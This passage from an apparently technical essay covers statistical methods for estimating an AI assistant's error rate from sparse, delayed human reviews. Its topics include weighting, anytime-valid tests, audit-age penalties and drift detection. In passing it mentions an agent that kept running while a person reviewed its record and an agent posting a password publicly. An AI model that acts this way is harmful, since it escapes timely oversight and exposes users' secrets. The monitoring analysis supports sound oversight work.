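The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 200 answers drawn uniformly. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the unflagged answers. One more error among them would raise the estimate from 4.8% to 5.7%, while one more among the flagged answers would raise it only to 4.9%. Because reviewers found just 2 errors in 100 unflagged answers, the full set of 9,000 could plausibly contain anywhere from about 20 to 630 wrong answers. The best split for measuring the overall rate is 53 flagged and 147 unflagged answers, which would lower the standard error to 1.2 points, but it is not the best split for catching errors.

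### Why a strict top-score rule can't be corrected

Now suppose the company reviews the 200 answers with the highest scores and finds 60 errors. The other 9,800 answers had no chance of review, so the reviewed answers don't represent them. The error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.6%, if the rest are all correct, to 98.6%, if they are all wrong. The upper figure is implausible, but the verdicts alone don't rule it out.

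The balanced incremental quantile filter has the same problem. The randomized strategies come closer to meeting the condition, but scikit-activeml's implementations of them select nothing while over budget.

Choosing a few of the reviewed answers at random makes the correction possible, but not precise. If the company reviews the top 180 answers and draws 20 at random from the remaining 9,820, each of those 20 stands for 491 answers. If 4% of the remaining answers are wrong, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points, nearly three times that of a uniform sample of 200.

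When a pipeline reviews very few outputs, even a fully random sample of the unflagged ones provides limited evidence. At Anthropic's pace of about 50 reviews a week, a company could use a whole week's reviews on unflagged transcripts, find nothing wrong, and still have a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the share of unflagged transcripts that are bad.

When the probability that each output was chosen for review is unknown, a correction has to rely on assumptions about the outputs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, observe that people tend to review fluent or high-impact outputs and leave weaker ones unread. Their method represents an AI judge's comparison of two answers as a direction in a space of text features, and reverses the judge's choice if that direction is too unlike those of comparisons that people have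 confirmed. The theory behind the method assumes that the confirmed comparisons are typical of all the comparisons the judge got right, but selective review is a good reason to doubt this.

### Daily prevalence at Pinterest

Pinterest uses inverse-probability weighting on a much larger scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has measured prevalence every day for more than a year. Prevalence here is the share of views that went to content violating a given policy, so each post counts in proportion to its views.

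Violations are rare, so the system favours posts that an existing safety model rates as risky. In its basic form, a post's chance of being drawn is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. If two posts have 1,000 views each and scores of 0.60 and 0.01, the risky one is 60 times as likely to be drawn. The estimate is then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i\,y_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i},$$

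where $C_i$ is the number of views, $y_i$ is 1 for a violation, and $p_i$ is the probability of drawing the post. The weights cancel out the preference for risky posts, so a worse safety model should make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Compared with sampling by views alone, this multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Samples typically range from 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day. Dobi and colleagues calculate that this is enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average level. Pinterest keeps the levels confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with other estimates.

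A single sample also supports separate estimates by country, by age of content or by where on the site people saw it. The company in the worked example could use its 200 reviews to estimate the error rate for tax questions, but if those were 5% of traffic, only about ten of the reviews would cover them.

The dashboards report an "effective sample size", which falls as the weights become more uneven. It can be misleading because it is calculated only from the weights and does not reflect how the monitor's flags help to separate wrong answers from acceptable ones. In the worked example, the formula gives 122 for the 200 reviews, yet the estimate is as precise as one from about 250 uniformly drawn answers.

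People couldn't label samples this large every day, so a language model labels them. People validate a random subsample, and policy experts maintain a reference set of correctly labelled posts. On such sets, the model's F1 score was within about 0.5% of the human reviewers' score, and using the model cost about 95% less.

Weighting corrects for how the system picked the posts, but it can't correct wrong labels. When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can badly distort the result. Suppose 0.5% of views go to violations, and the labelling model catches 90% of violations but also wrongly marks 1% of harmless content as violations. The measured prevalence is then about 1.4%, nearly three times the true figure. If true prevalence rose by half, the measured figure would rise by only 15%.

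A standard formula can remove this bias. If $r$ is the share of violations the model catches and $f$ is its false positive rate, the corrected prevalence is $(\hat\theta - f)/(r - f)$. Dobi and colleagues prefer to leave their main figure uncorrected and track $r$ and $f$ separately. This keeps the figure simple but makes its absolute level harder to interpret.

### Combining an automated judge with human verdicts

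Another option is to let an automated judge score every output and use human verdicts to correct its average. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimator

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + (y_i - f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the judge's prediction, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person reviews the answer and 0 otherwise. It takes the judge's average over all answers, then adds the weighted differences between the human verdicts and the judge's predictions.

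In the worked example, treat the monitor's flag as a prediction that the answer is wrong.

1. The monitor predicts 1,000 wrong answers.
2. Reviewers find that 70 of the 100 flagged answers they read are acceptable. Each stands for 10, so subtract 700.
3. They find 2 wrong answers that the monitor missed. Each stands for 90, so add 180.

The result is again 480, or 4.8%. The monitor adds nothing here because the company already used its flags to divide the answers into two groups. A finer score would help if it separated wrong answers from acceptable ones within each group.

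The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the selection probabilities are correct. Even a judge that called every answer wrong wouldn't bias it. But a bad judge makes the estimate noisier. For a fixed set of answers and independent draws, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right).$$

An answer adds to the variance only if the judge gets it wrong, and it adds a lot if its chance of review is small. Reviews therefore reduce the variance most where the judge makes the most mistakes. Zrnic and Candès show that the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error.

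Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of 9,000 ordinary answers and 25% of 1,000 legal ones. The square roots of these error rates are 0.1 and 0.5, so a legal answer should have five times the chance of review, even though the judge is 25 times as likely to be wrong about it. With 200 reviews, about 71 should go to legal answers and 129 to ordinary ones. The standard error is then 0.97 points, compared with 1.29 if every answer has the same chance of review. Uniform selection would need about 350 reviews to reach the same standard error.

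In tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. The classical methods did not use a model's predictions, so the figure combines the benefits of having predictions and of choosing well which items to label.

### A judge that is confidently wrong

In practice, a company doesn't know where its judge makes mistakes. The obvious substitute is the judge's own uncertainty, which again overlooks confident errors.

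Suppose the monitor passes 100 answers a day that confuse the two similarly named drugs, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. If the average uncertainty is 0.20 and the company selects answers for review in proportion to their uncertainty, each of these answers has a 0.2% chance of review. On about four days in five, reviewers see none of them, and the estimate omits one percentage point of errors. When reviewers see one, it counts as 500 wrong answers and adds five percentage points to the estimated error rate.

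The estimate is still right on average, but these 100 answers alone give it a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 0.7 points under uniform selection. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same problem in real data. When they used a model's poor uncertainty estimates to choose whom to survey about a presidential candidate, the results were less precise than with uniform selection.

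Zrnic and Candès reduce the risk by mixing the two kinds of selection:

$$\pi^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)\,\pi + \tau\,\pi^{\text{unif}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the paper's default when items arrive one at a time, each drug answer has a 1.1% chance of review, and the drug answers' contribution to the standard error falls from 2.2 to about 0.95 points. The mixture also keeps every probability above zero, even when the rule has used more labels than planned.

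Li and colleagues choose the mixture from data. They first collect some labels to estimate where the model errs, then look for the mixture with the lowest variance, allowing that those estimates may be wrong. If the estimates look unreliable, the rule moves towards uniform selection.

Li and colleagues tested this on the survey, on census data and on three text-labelling tasks, where GPT-4o stated its own confidence. Selecting in proportion to that stated uncertainty often gave wide intervals, but the mixed rule was essentially never less precise than uniform selection. The formal guarantee holds only when the sample is large and the mixture is well estimated. They also warn that a poorly chosen safety margin can push the rule too close to uniform selection or too far from it.

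*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning how to turn uncertainty scores into selection probabilities. Careful selection can also help measure how closely an AI judge agrees with people. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) compared seven ways of choosing the items people label for this purpose, and the best improved the precision of the agreement measure by up to 41% over random selection.

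### Checking the results repeatedly

Repeating a standard test as verdicts come in raises the risk of a false alarm well above 5%, as the rolling-window tests on unchanging streams showed. The risk grows quickly even with one test a day.

Suppose the true error rate stays at exactly 5%, and every evening the company tests whether all the verdicts so far are consistent with that rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenings and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% if the company keeps testing indefinitely.

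An anytime-valid method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the company checks the results or when it stops. One way to build one is to bet against the claim being tested. For example, if the claim is that the error rate is at most 5%, the company could bet that it is 10%.

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After a wrong answer, multiply the stake by $0.10/0.05 = 2$.
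3. After an acceptable answer, multiply it by $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.95$.
4. Reject the claim if the stake reaches 20.

If the error rate really is 5%, the stake doesn't grow on average, because $0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0.947 = 1$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. In general, stopping when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$ limits the risk of a false alarm to $\alpha$. If the error rate is actually 10%, the stake reaches 20 after about 160 random reviews on average.

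A similar bet against every possible error rate gives a confidence sequence, an interval that the company can update after each verdict. With 95% probability, all the updated intervals contain the true rate.

### How many labels an anytime-valid audit needs

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine confidence sequences with automated judgements and weighted human audits in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. Their main test on real data measured how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. They used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on such pairs, and planned to audit about 20% of them. Three cheaper AI judges assessed every pair.

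The method, AAELI, audits pairs at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It then uses those labels to estimate how hard each pair's human label is to predict from the judges' judgments, and audits the harder pairs more often. Every pair keeps a minimum chance of being audited, so no label gets a very large weight.

The true agreement rate was about 62%. The table shows how many human labels AAELI needed, on average, for an interval 10 points wide on this data set and two others. The closest competing method was an anytime-valid version of the method by Li and colleagues.

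| Task | AAELI | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on Chatbot Arena | about 870 | about 1,100 |
| Political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 |
| Misinformation in headlines | 616 | 742 |

Being able to stop at any time requires more labels. If the sample size were fixed in advance and the data analyzed only once, at the end, about 360 random labels would give an equally wide 95% interval for the Chatbot Arena figure, without any AI judges. A company that can wait for a scheduled monthly report may not need an anytime-valid method.

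Choosing the right items accounted for only part of the saving. In a simulation, AAELI's selection rule required 10.4% fewer labels than uniform auditing to produce an interval 6 points wide. Gao and colleagues also compared the statistical methods alone, using uniform auditing throughout, and AAELI required 36.4% fewer labels than a standard alternative to produce an interval 7 points wide.

Auditing the pairs the judges were least certain about did about as well as uniform auditing, while auditing the pairs they disagreed on most did clearly worse. AAELI's rule did better because it estimated how much the human labels vary. It would therefore audit contested political questions more often, which makes sense when the goal is to estimate average human opinion.

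The intervals stayed valid in simulations where the judges were biased, made the same mistakes as each other, or all failed on the same 8% of items. But the method assumes accurate human labels and a population that doesn't change. At 50 reviews a week, collecting 870 labels would take 17 weeks, and few AI systems stay the same for that long.

### Searching for a weak spot

Some audits look for one kind of input on which a system performs badly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to test the claim that a system meets a minimum accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor can change where it looks after every verdict, and each new verdict from a suspected weak group raises or lowers the stake.

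They tested the method on a language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other social circumstances from clinical notes. People had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline's outputs matched the human labels 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The minimum accuracy was 83%.

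The auditor began with 20 random comparisons. After each further label, it retrained a small model to predict where the pipeline would fail, and then usually picked a case from the group with the lowest predicted accuracy. It could use up to 400 labels, and Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment 40 times. The auditor sampled less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency.

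The best of the four betting rules updated its estimate of the failure rate as it went and allowed for a period of searching before the auditor found a weak group. It detected failures more often and with fewer labels than the other three. An auditor that knew the weak categories in advance was even faster.

The search was fairly easy because 11 of the 28 categories fell below the minimum. Each category made up only 3.6% of the comparisons, so a single weak one would have been too small to count. The labels already existed, so no one reviewed cases during the audit.

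The method is more flexible than inverse-probability weighting because it doesn't need a known selection probability for every case in the population. But Zhou and colleagues note that labels from such a search can't establish average performance. A company could learn that its assistant handles some group of questions badly without learning whether its overall error rate is 5% or 15%.

The method can also pass a system, but only after the auditor has had a set number of attempts, 40 in this experiment. A pass means that this particular auditor didn't find a weak group. In a separate test on science questions with simulated failures, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness in chemistry.

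## What old reviews can show about current outputs

Correcting for uneven selection gives the error rate for the days the reviewed answers came from. A company usually wants today's error rate, but in the worked example its newest verdicts are on answers from five days ago. If only the mix of questions has changed since then, the company can reweight the old verdicts to match today's mix. If the correct verdicts have also changed, no method can get today's error rate from the old verdicts without assuming how fast the correct verdicts change.

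### Reweighting old verdicts to today's questions

In the earlier example, tax questions rose from 5% of traffic to 30%. The company has 1,000 verdicts on randomly chosen answers from before the change.

| | Tax questions | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reviews | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Share of old traffic | 5% | 95% | |
| Share of today's traffic | 30% | 70% | |
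| Weight of each review | 6 | 0.74 | |
| Weighted errors | 60 | 28 | 88 |

Each old review of a tax answer now counts six times, because the share of tax questions is six times as large. The estimated error rate is 8.8%, compared with 4.8% in the raw verdicts. If the company hadn't picked the answers at random, it would also divide each weight by the answer's selection probability.

The new estimate is less precise. Its standard error is 1.8 percentage points, up from 0.7, because it depends mostly on 50 reviews of tax answers.

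Reweighting fails for a type of question that has no old reviews. Suppose the assistant has just started to accept photos, and questions about photos make up 5% of today's traffic. If the error rate on everything else is 8.8%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8.4%, if all the photo answers are right, to 13.4%, if they are all wrong. Leaving the photo answers out means assuming they are as good as the rest. If reviewers quickly checked just 20 of them and found two wrong, the range would shrink from five percentage points to about 1.5.

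### When the records are at fault

The general method is importance weighting, which compares how common each combination of features is now with how common it was before. It assumes that answers with the same recorded features are as likely to be wrong as they used to be. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fault in the records can break this assumption.

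Their example is a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They estimated its F1 score without current labels, using importance weighting and optimal transport. Optimal transport makes nearly the opposite assumption to importance weighting, that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes haven't, so it pairs each new record with an old one and uses the old one's label. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1.

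| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set activity to zero for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the kind of change it assumed. When the two changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

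The same could happen to the company if it sorts questions by topic automatically. If a bug makes the sorter label 30% of questions as tax questions when the true share is still 5%, the reweighted estimate rises to 8.8% even though the assistant has not got worse. Someone can check for this by reading a few dozen of the questions labelled as tax questions, without judging the answers. Leest and colleagues use records of the data pipeline to reproduce the fault on old labelled data. In their tests with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally gave better estimates.

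### Two worlds with the same records

Reweighting also can't help if a drug regulator withdraws a dose recommendation, because some answers that were right last week are now wrong. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that a company can't guarantee the quality of its current automated decisions from old verdicts and current data alone. The paper considers a fraud team that lets software approve or block some payments and sends the rest to analysts. The proof for approvals has four steps.

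1. Collect everything the team has observed so far: every payment and its score, which payments it audited, and every verdict that has arrived.
2. Take any rule that uses these records to decide which of today's payments to approve automatically.
3. Imagine one world in which all of those payments are legitimate and another in which they are all fraudulent. No verdicts on them have arrived, so the records are identical in both worlds.
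4. The rule therefore approves the same payments in both. All its approvals are right in one world and wrong in the other.

So if a rule approves anything, it can't guarantee in every possible world that the fraudulent share of its current approvals is at most 2%, or at most any other figure below 100%.

The proof allows any change between the old payments and the new ones. It doesn't show that a sudden collapse is likely or that automation is unsafe. Guarantees are still possible if there is a limit to how labels can change, and ordinary statistics can still describe past payments whose verdicts have arrived.

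*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that estimating a classifier's accuracy on new unlabelled data requires assumptions about how the data has changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help. The extra inputs give a more precise picture of the input data but can't show how the labels have changed.

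Two standard assumptions can give very different estimates of the current error rate. Suppose tax questions rise from 5% to 10% of traffic. If each topic keeps its error rate, the overall rate becomes 5.6%. The other assumption, called label shift, is that the overall error rate changes while the mix of topics among wrong answers, and among right ones, stays the same. Before the change, tax questions made up 21% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. With those shares fixed, about 35% of all answers would have to be wrong for tax questions to reach 10% of traffic.

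Label shift would be an odd assumption for a chatbot. It makes more sense in an epidemic, when more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. Choosing between the two assumptions requires knowledge of the situation, because the rise in tax questions is consistent with both assumptions.

### Charging for the age of the evidence

Deng's remedy, freshness-constrained audit capacity (FCAC), requires an explicit assumption about how fast the error rate can rise. It uses random audits that have matured, meaning that their verdicts have arrived, and allows automation only if

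$$U + L \cdot \bar a \le \alpha,$$

where $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the audits, $L$ is the assumed maximum rise in the error rate per day, $\bar a$ is the mean age of the audited items in days, and $\alpha$ is the risk limit. With $k$ errors in $n$ audits, $U$ is the value above $k/n$ that solves

$$n\left[q \ln\frac{q}{U} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-U}\right] = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad q = \frac{k}{n},$$

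where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low.

Suppose the company audits a random sample of 400 answers that its monitor passed and finds that 4 are wrong. For a single test at 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $U$ is about 2.7%. If the limit is 4% and the error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, whether the audit shows that the current error rate is within the limit depends on how old the audited answers are.

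- At a mean age of 10 days, the total is $2.7 + 1.0 = 3.7\%$, and the answers pass.
- At a mean age of 20 days, it is $2.7 + 2.0 = 4.7\%$, and they fail.

At 40 days, the charge for age alone reaches 4 points, so no number of error-free reviews would be enough.

Pooling more days of audits lowers $U$ but raises the mean age. The table assumes 20 random audits a day, a five-day delay and an error rate of 1% among the audited answers.

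| Days pooled | Audits | Upper bound | Charge for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3.79% | 0.95 | 4.74% |
| 20 | 400 | 2.74% | 1.45 | 4.19% |
| 40 | 800 | 2.12% | 2.45 | 4.57% |

The lowest total is about 4.2%, so no window meets a 4% limit. With 200 random audits a day, an eight-day window would lower the total to 2.6%. The company has to choose the window before it looks at the verdicts. If it tries several windows and keeps the best, it needs a stricter test.

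FCAC is also stricter than this single test, because it tests up to 40 score thresholds for each action in every period and divides its 5% risk among them. In the first period, 4 errors in 400 audits would then give a bound of 4.4%, which is above the 4% limit even if nothing changes.

The single test would be of little use at Anthropic's pace of review. Even if every review were a random audit, none found an error and verdicts took a week, the lowest possible total would be about 3.5% at the same assumed rate of change. That is presumably far above the true rate of serious misbehaviour.

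### Results on three financial-crime datasets

Deng tested FCAC on online purchases (IEEE-CIS), card payments (ULB-Worldline) and cryptocurrency transactions (Elliptic++). Deng simulated the audits by revealing a random share of the datasets' existing labels after a delay of three periods. A period is a day for the purchases, an hour for the card payments and one of the dataset's own time steps for the cryptocurrency transactions.

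| | Online purchases | Card payments | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approved items | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share audited at random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Automated, assuming no drift | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by people, assuming no drift | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Automated, assuming a rise of 1% of the limit per period | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| Automated, assuming 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
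| Automated, assuming 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shares automated and reviewed add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automated items.

The headline figures of 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% are based on the assumption that the error rate can't rise at all, which removes the method's distinguishing feature, its penalty for older reviews. For online purchases, allowing for a rise of 0.05 points a day, or 2.5% of the limit, ends nearly all automation. At the 0.1 points a day in the worked example, FCAC automated nothing.

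With the assumed drift set to zero ($L = 0$), FCAC also needed 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points more human review than a comparable method with no penalty for the age of reviews. Deng attributes this difference to the age penalty, but that penalty is zero when $L = 0$. The difference more likely comes from the evidence windows or from how each method computes its bounds.

Average fraud among approved items stayed below the limit in all three datasets, though only just for cryptocurrency, at 1.93%. In the cryptocurrency data, the error rate exceeded its limit in about a fifth of the periods in which FCAC automated an action. This doesn't refute the guarantee, which covers the underlying risk rather than the errors that happen to occur in each period. The card-payment result depended heavily on which payments the program happened to audit, with automation ranging from about 33% to 96% between runs.

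The tests also show that more auditing can reduce people's total work. For online purchases with a three-day delay, people reviewed 27.0% of items at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. FCAC needs enough audits to have evidence for automating, but too many audits take up the time that automation saves.

### Who sets the rate of change

FCAC can't calculate $L$, so the organisation has to choose it before looking at the verdicts. Deng suggests basing it on policy, past data or a stress test, but past data may not help much. When Deng tried to bound past changes from the early part of each dataset, there were so few audits that the median upper limits were 8 to 16 times the risk limit.

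The company in the worked example would have a similar problem. If its error rate stayed at 5% and it made 1,400 random reviews a week, comparing one week with the next still couldn't rule out a rise of 1.4 percentage points, or 0.2 points a day, twice the rate assumed in the example. Comparing whole months would give a tighter limit but could miss a sudden change that lasted a few days.

If the assumed rate is too low, the guaranteed limit rises by the shortfall times the age of the evidence. Suppose the company assumes 0.1 percentage points a day but the true maximum is 0.3. If the evidence is 10 days old, a nominal limit of 4% is actually 6%.

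Deng simulated cases in which the current risk was 5% above the limit (for example, 2.1% for a limit of 2%), so the test should have rejected automation. The table shows the highest rate at which the test wrongly approved it.

| Assumed change compared with the true change | Unsafe cases approved |
|---|---|
| None | 99.96% |
| Half | 60.6% |
| Equal | 4.1% |
| One and a half times | 0.05% |

The test approved 29.5% of safe cases on average when the assumption was correct, but only 1.2% when the assumption was overly cautious, at 1.5 times the correct value.

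A team that wants to automate more therefore has a reason to choose a low rate, and someone outside the team should probably set it. FCAC helps by reporting the highest rate at which its decision would still stand. In the example record that Deng prints, the system approved 2,777 online purchases on the strength of 6,643 audits with a mean age of 15 days. The upper bound was 1.906% and the limit 2%. That approval would have failed if the assumed rise had been more than about 0.006 points a day. (In the event, 1.48% of the purchases were fraudulent.)

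A daily rate also describes a new model release poorly. If the new version raises the error rate from 5% to 15% overnight, covering the jump with evidence 10 days old would take an assumed rise of one point a day. The allowance for age would then be 10 points, which is too large for any useful limit. On the day of a release, the company should set aside verdicts on the old version for this test and start again with reviews of the new one.

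### Signals that arrive before the verdicts

While companies wait for verdicts, they watch proxies, which are signals available sooner. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* sorts these into seven kinds and rates how well each detects changes in the inputs and in the correct labels. The ratings are the paper's own judgements, and the examples apply them to the assistant.

| Signal | Example | Changed inputs | Changed labels |
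|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | The monitor flags more answers | Strong | None |
| Features | Questions get longer | Strong | None |
| Uncertainty | The monitor becomes less confident | Moderate | Weak |
| Disagreement | Two monitors give different scores | Moderate | Moderate |
| Operations | Users complain more | Weak | Moderate |
| Early labels | The first verdicts on a day's answers | Weak | Moderate |
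| Substitute labels | An AI judge rates answers | Moderate | Moderate |

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested scores, features and uncertainty on about 590,000 online payments, divided into one reference month and five later ones. When the test added noise to three features, the combined signal detected the change in all five later months, whether or not the labels also changed. It detected no change when only the labels changed.

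That zero was certain in advance because none of the three signals uses labels. The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the test counted a change as detected if the signal differed enough from its value for the same month without the change, a comparison that a company can never make.

The monitor can stay confident after the correct labels change, as with the dose answers. An error rate estimated from its confidence will then usually be too low, at a time when the company most needs an accurate estimate.

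Several methods are designed to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present D3M, which uses disagreement between models. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data, and report few false alarms when the inputs change without making the model worse. D3M could help the company avoid a false alarm over crossword questions that the assistant answers well. But two monitors trained on the old rule for medicine doses would still agree after the rule changed.

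*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that estimates performance as data changes gradually and requests labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of labels if they arrive quickly enough. The method works less well when data changes suddenly, and may then need labels often.

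An AI judge can score every answer at once, but its scores must be converted into likely human verdicts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) learns this conversion from past verdicts and warns that a change in the system or its environment can make it inaccurate. For example, among answers the judge scores at 0.8, people might accept 90% from the old version but only 75% from a new version that writes wrong answers more persuasively. The method includes a test for this problem. By the logic of Deng's proof, such a test needs at least a few human verdicts on the new version.

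Companies mostly monitor inputs and scores. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, found only two that describe monitoring for changes in the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes.

Complaints can reveal problems that other signals miss, but they are hard to interpret. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, had got worse. At first, the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its own use reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026), the causes were three unrelated product changes that affected different traffic at different times.

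One of these changes was an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic added it on 16 April and removed it on 20 April after finding that it hurt coding quality. With a five-day review delay, the first verdict on an affected answer would have arrived on 21 April, the day after the removal. A company should therefore log changes to prompts and product settings as carefully as model releases, so it can later match each verdict to the version that produced the answer.

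### Latency, censoring and auditing

A verdict can be missing because it is late or because nobody will ever request it. The framework by Prati and de Faria keeps these cases apart with an indicator for each item:

$$O_k(t) = \mathbf{1}[k + \Delta_k \le t] \cdot A_k.$$

Item $k$ has a usable label at time $t$ only if someone will label it at all ($A_k = 1$) and its delay $\Delta_k$ has passed. If reviewers read an answer after a five-day delay, its usable-label indicator is 0 for five days and then 1, but it stays at 0 if the answer never goes to review.

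The framework also distinguishes censoring, where the model's own decision determines which items get labels, from auditing, where items are chosen under a separate policy, such as a random draw. Censoring produces selective feedback, as in lending. A bank can combine the two by observing the outcomes of all accepted loans and approving a random 10% of the applicants its model would reject.

Prati and de Faria simulated this combination and estimated the model's recall, here the share of bad loans it flags. The first results column uses only the labels that had arrived, and the second also uses the model's estimated probabilities in place of the missing labels.

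| What was missing | Bias, arrived labels only | Bias, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels | +0.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Labels for most flagged loans | −43.1 points | +1.3 points |
| Both | −43.1 points | +1.4 points |

Late labels alone did almost no harm, while censoring made the estimate useless unless the method filled the gaps. But the delays were short compared with the period the estimate covered, and the relationship between applicants and repayment never changed. The result therefore supports randomly auditing unflagged outputs more than tolerating late reviews.

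Filling the gaps with the model's predictions can also make the estimate worse. When labels for bad loans took much longer than labels for good ones but every label eventually arrived, the estimate from the arrived labels alone had almost no bias, and filling the gaps added 5.5 points of bias. If labels take longer to arrive than the window lasts, the estimate consists entirely of the model's predictions.

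On real card-fraud data with simulated censoring and delays, filling in the missing labels reduced the bias in recall from about −42 points to −14. Inverse-probability weighting with the exact audit probabilities reduced it to less than half a point.

Once verdicts arrive, the framework can help show whether the monitor has got worse or errors have become more common. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 300 of 480 wrong answers and 700 of 9,520 acceptable ones, so 30% of its flags were correct. If the number of wrong answers doubles and the monitor still flags the same share of wrong answers and the same share of acceptable ones, 47% of its flags will be correct, although the monitor has not improved.

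Prati and de Faria therefore track those two shares separately. In their tests, this raised no extra false alarms when only the frequency of the classes changed. But a fall in the catch rate shows up only in wrong answers, which are scarce. The detector flagged a 20-point fall in 19% of runs with about 25 positive cases after the change, and in 85% of runs with about 250. If 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, reviewing 200 random answers a day would find about ten wrong ones, so collecting 250 would take about 25 days.

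## Reviewing to teach a model, to catch errors or to measure them

Reviewing 200 random answers a day gives the company a sound estimate of its assistant's error rate, but finds only about ten wrong answers. If the company used all 200 reviews on answers that its monitor flagged, it would find about 60 wrong answers but learn nothing about the answers that the monitor passed. The better plan depends on the purpose of the reviews. In active learning, the purpose is to teach a model. In card fraud, where people have long reviewed a tiny share of a fast stream of payments, the main purpose is to stop losses, and simply checking the riskiest payments has proved hard to beat.

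### Three purposes and their rankings

Each purpose leads to a different choice among the day's answers.

- To teach a model, review the answers whose verdicts should most improve its later predictions. Probabilistic active learning estimates this directly, as an expected gain in accuracy.
- To catch errors, review the answers where a review should prevent the most harm. This is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the harm it would do, times the chance that someone can still prevent that harm.
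- To measure the error rate, give every answer some chance of review, and a higher chance to answers whose verdicts are hard to predict.

Suppose the monitor flags an answer about tax deductions, and the company already has 20 verdicts on very similar answers, six of them "wrong". The new answer has roughly a 30% chance of being wrong, so it is a good candidate for catching errors. The expected gain for teaching the model is zero, because one more verdict couldn't change the majority. For measurement, the answer should be about three times as likely to be reviewed as one with a 2% chance of being wrong.

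Delay also matters more for some purposes than for others. A verdict that arrives after five days can still help train a model and, with an allowance for its age, contribute to an estimate. It can prevent harm only if someone can still correct the output. For example, a programmer can undo a coding agent's faulty change to a program, but can't make a password secret again after the agent has posted it publicly.

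If review is late, few errors may be corrected in time. Suppose that each day, half of the users who haven't yet acted on a wrong answer do so. After five days, only 3% still haven't acted, so a correction would come in time for about two of the 60 errors that reviewers could find in a day's flagged answers. The company could prevent more harm by holding risky answers back until someone has read them, though users would then have to wait. Quick reading isn't sufficient either, since in the incident that OpenAI disclosed, the agent kept running long after a person had begun to read its record.

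### Four ways to spend 200 reviews

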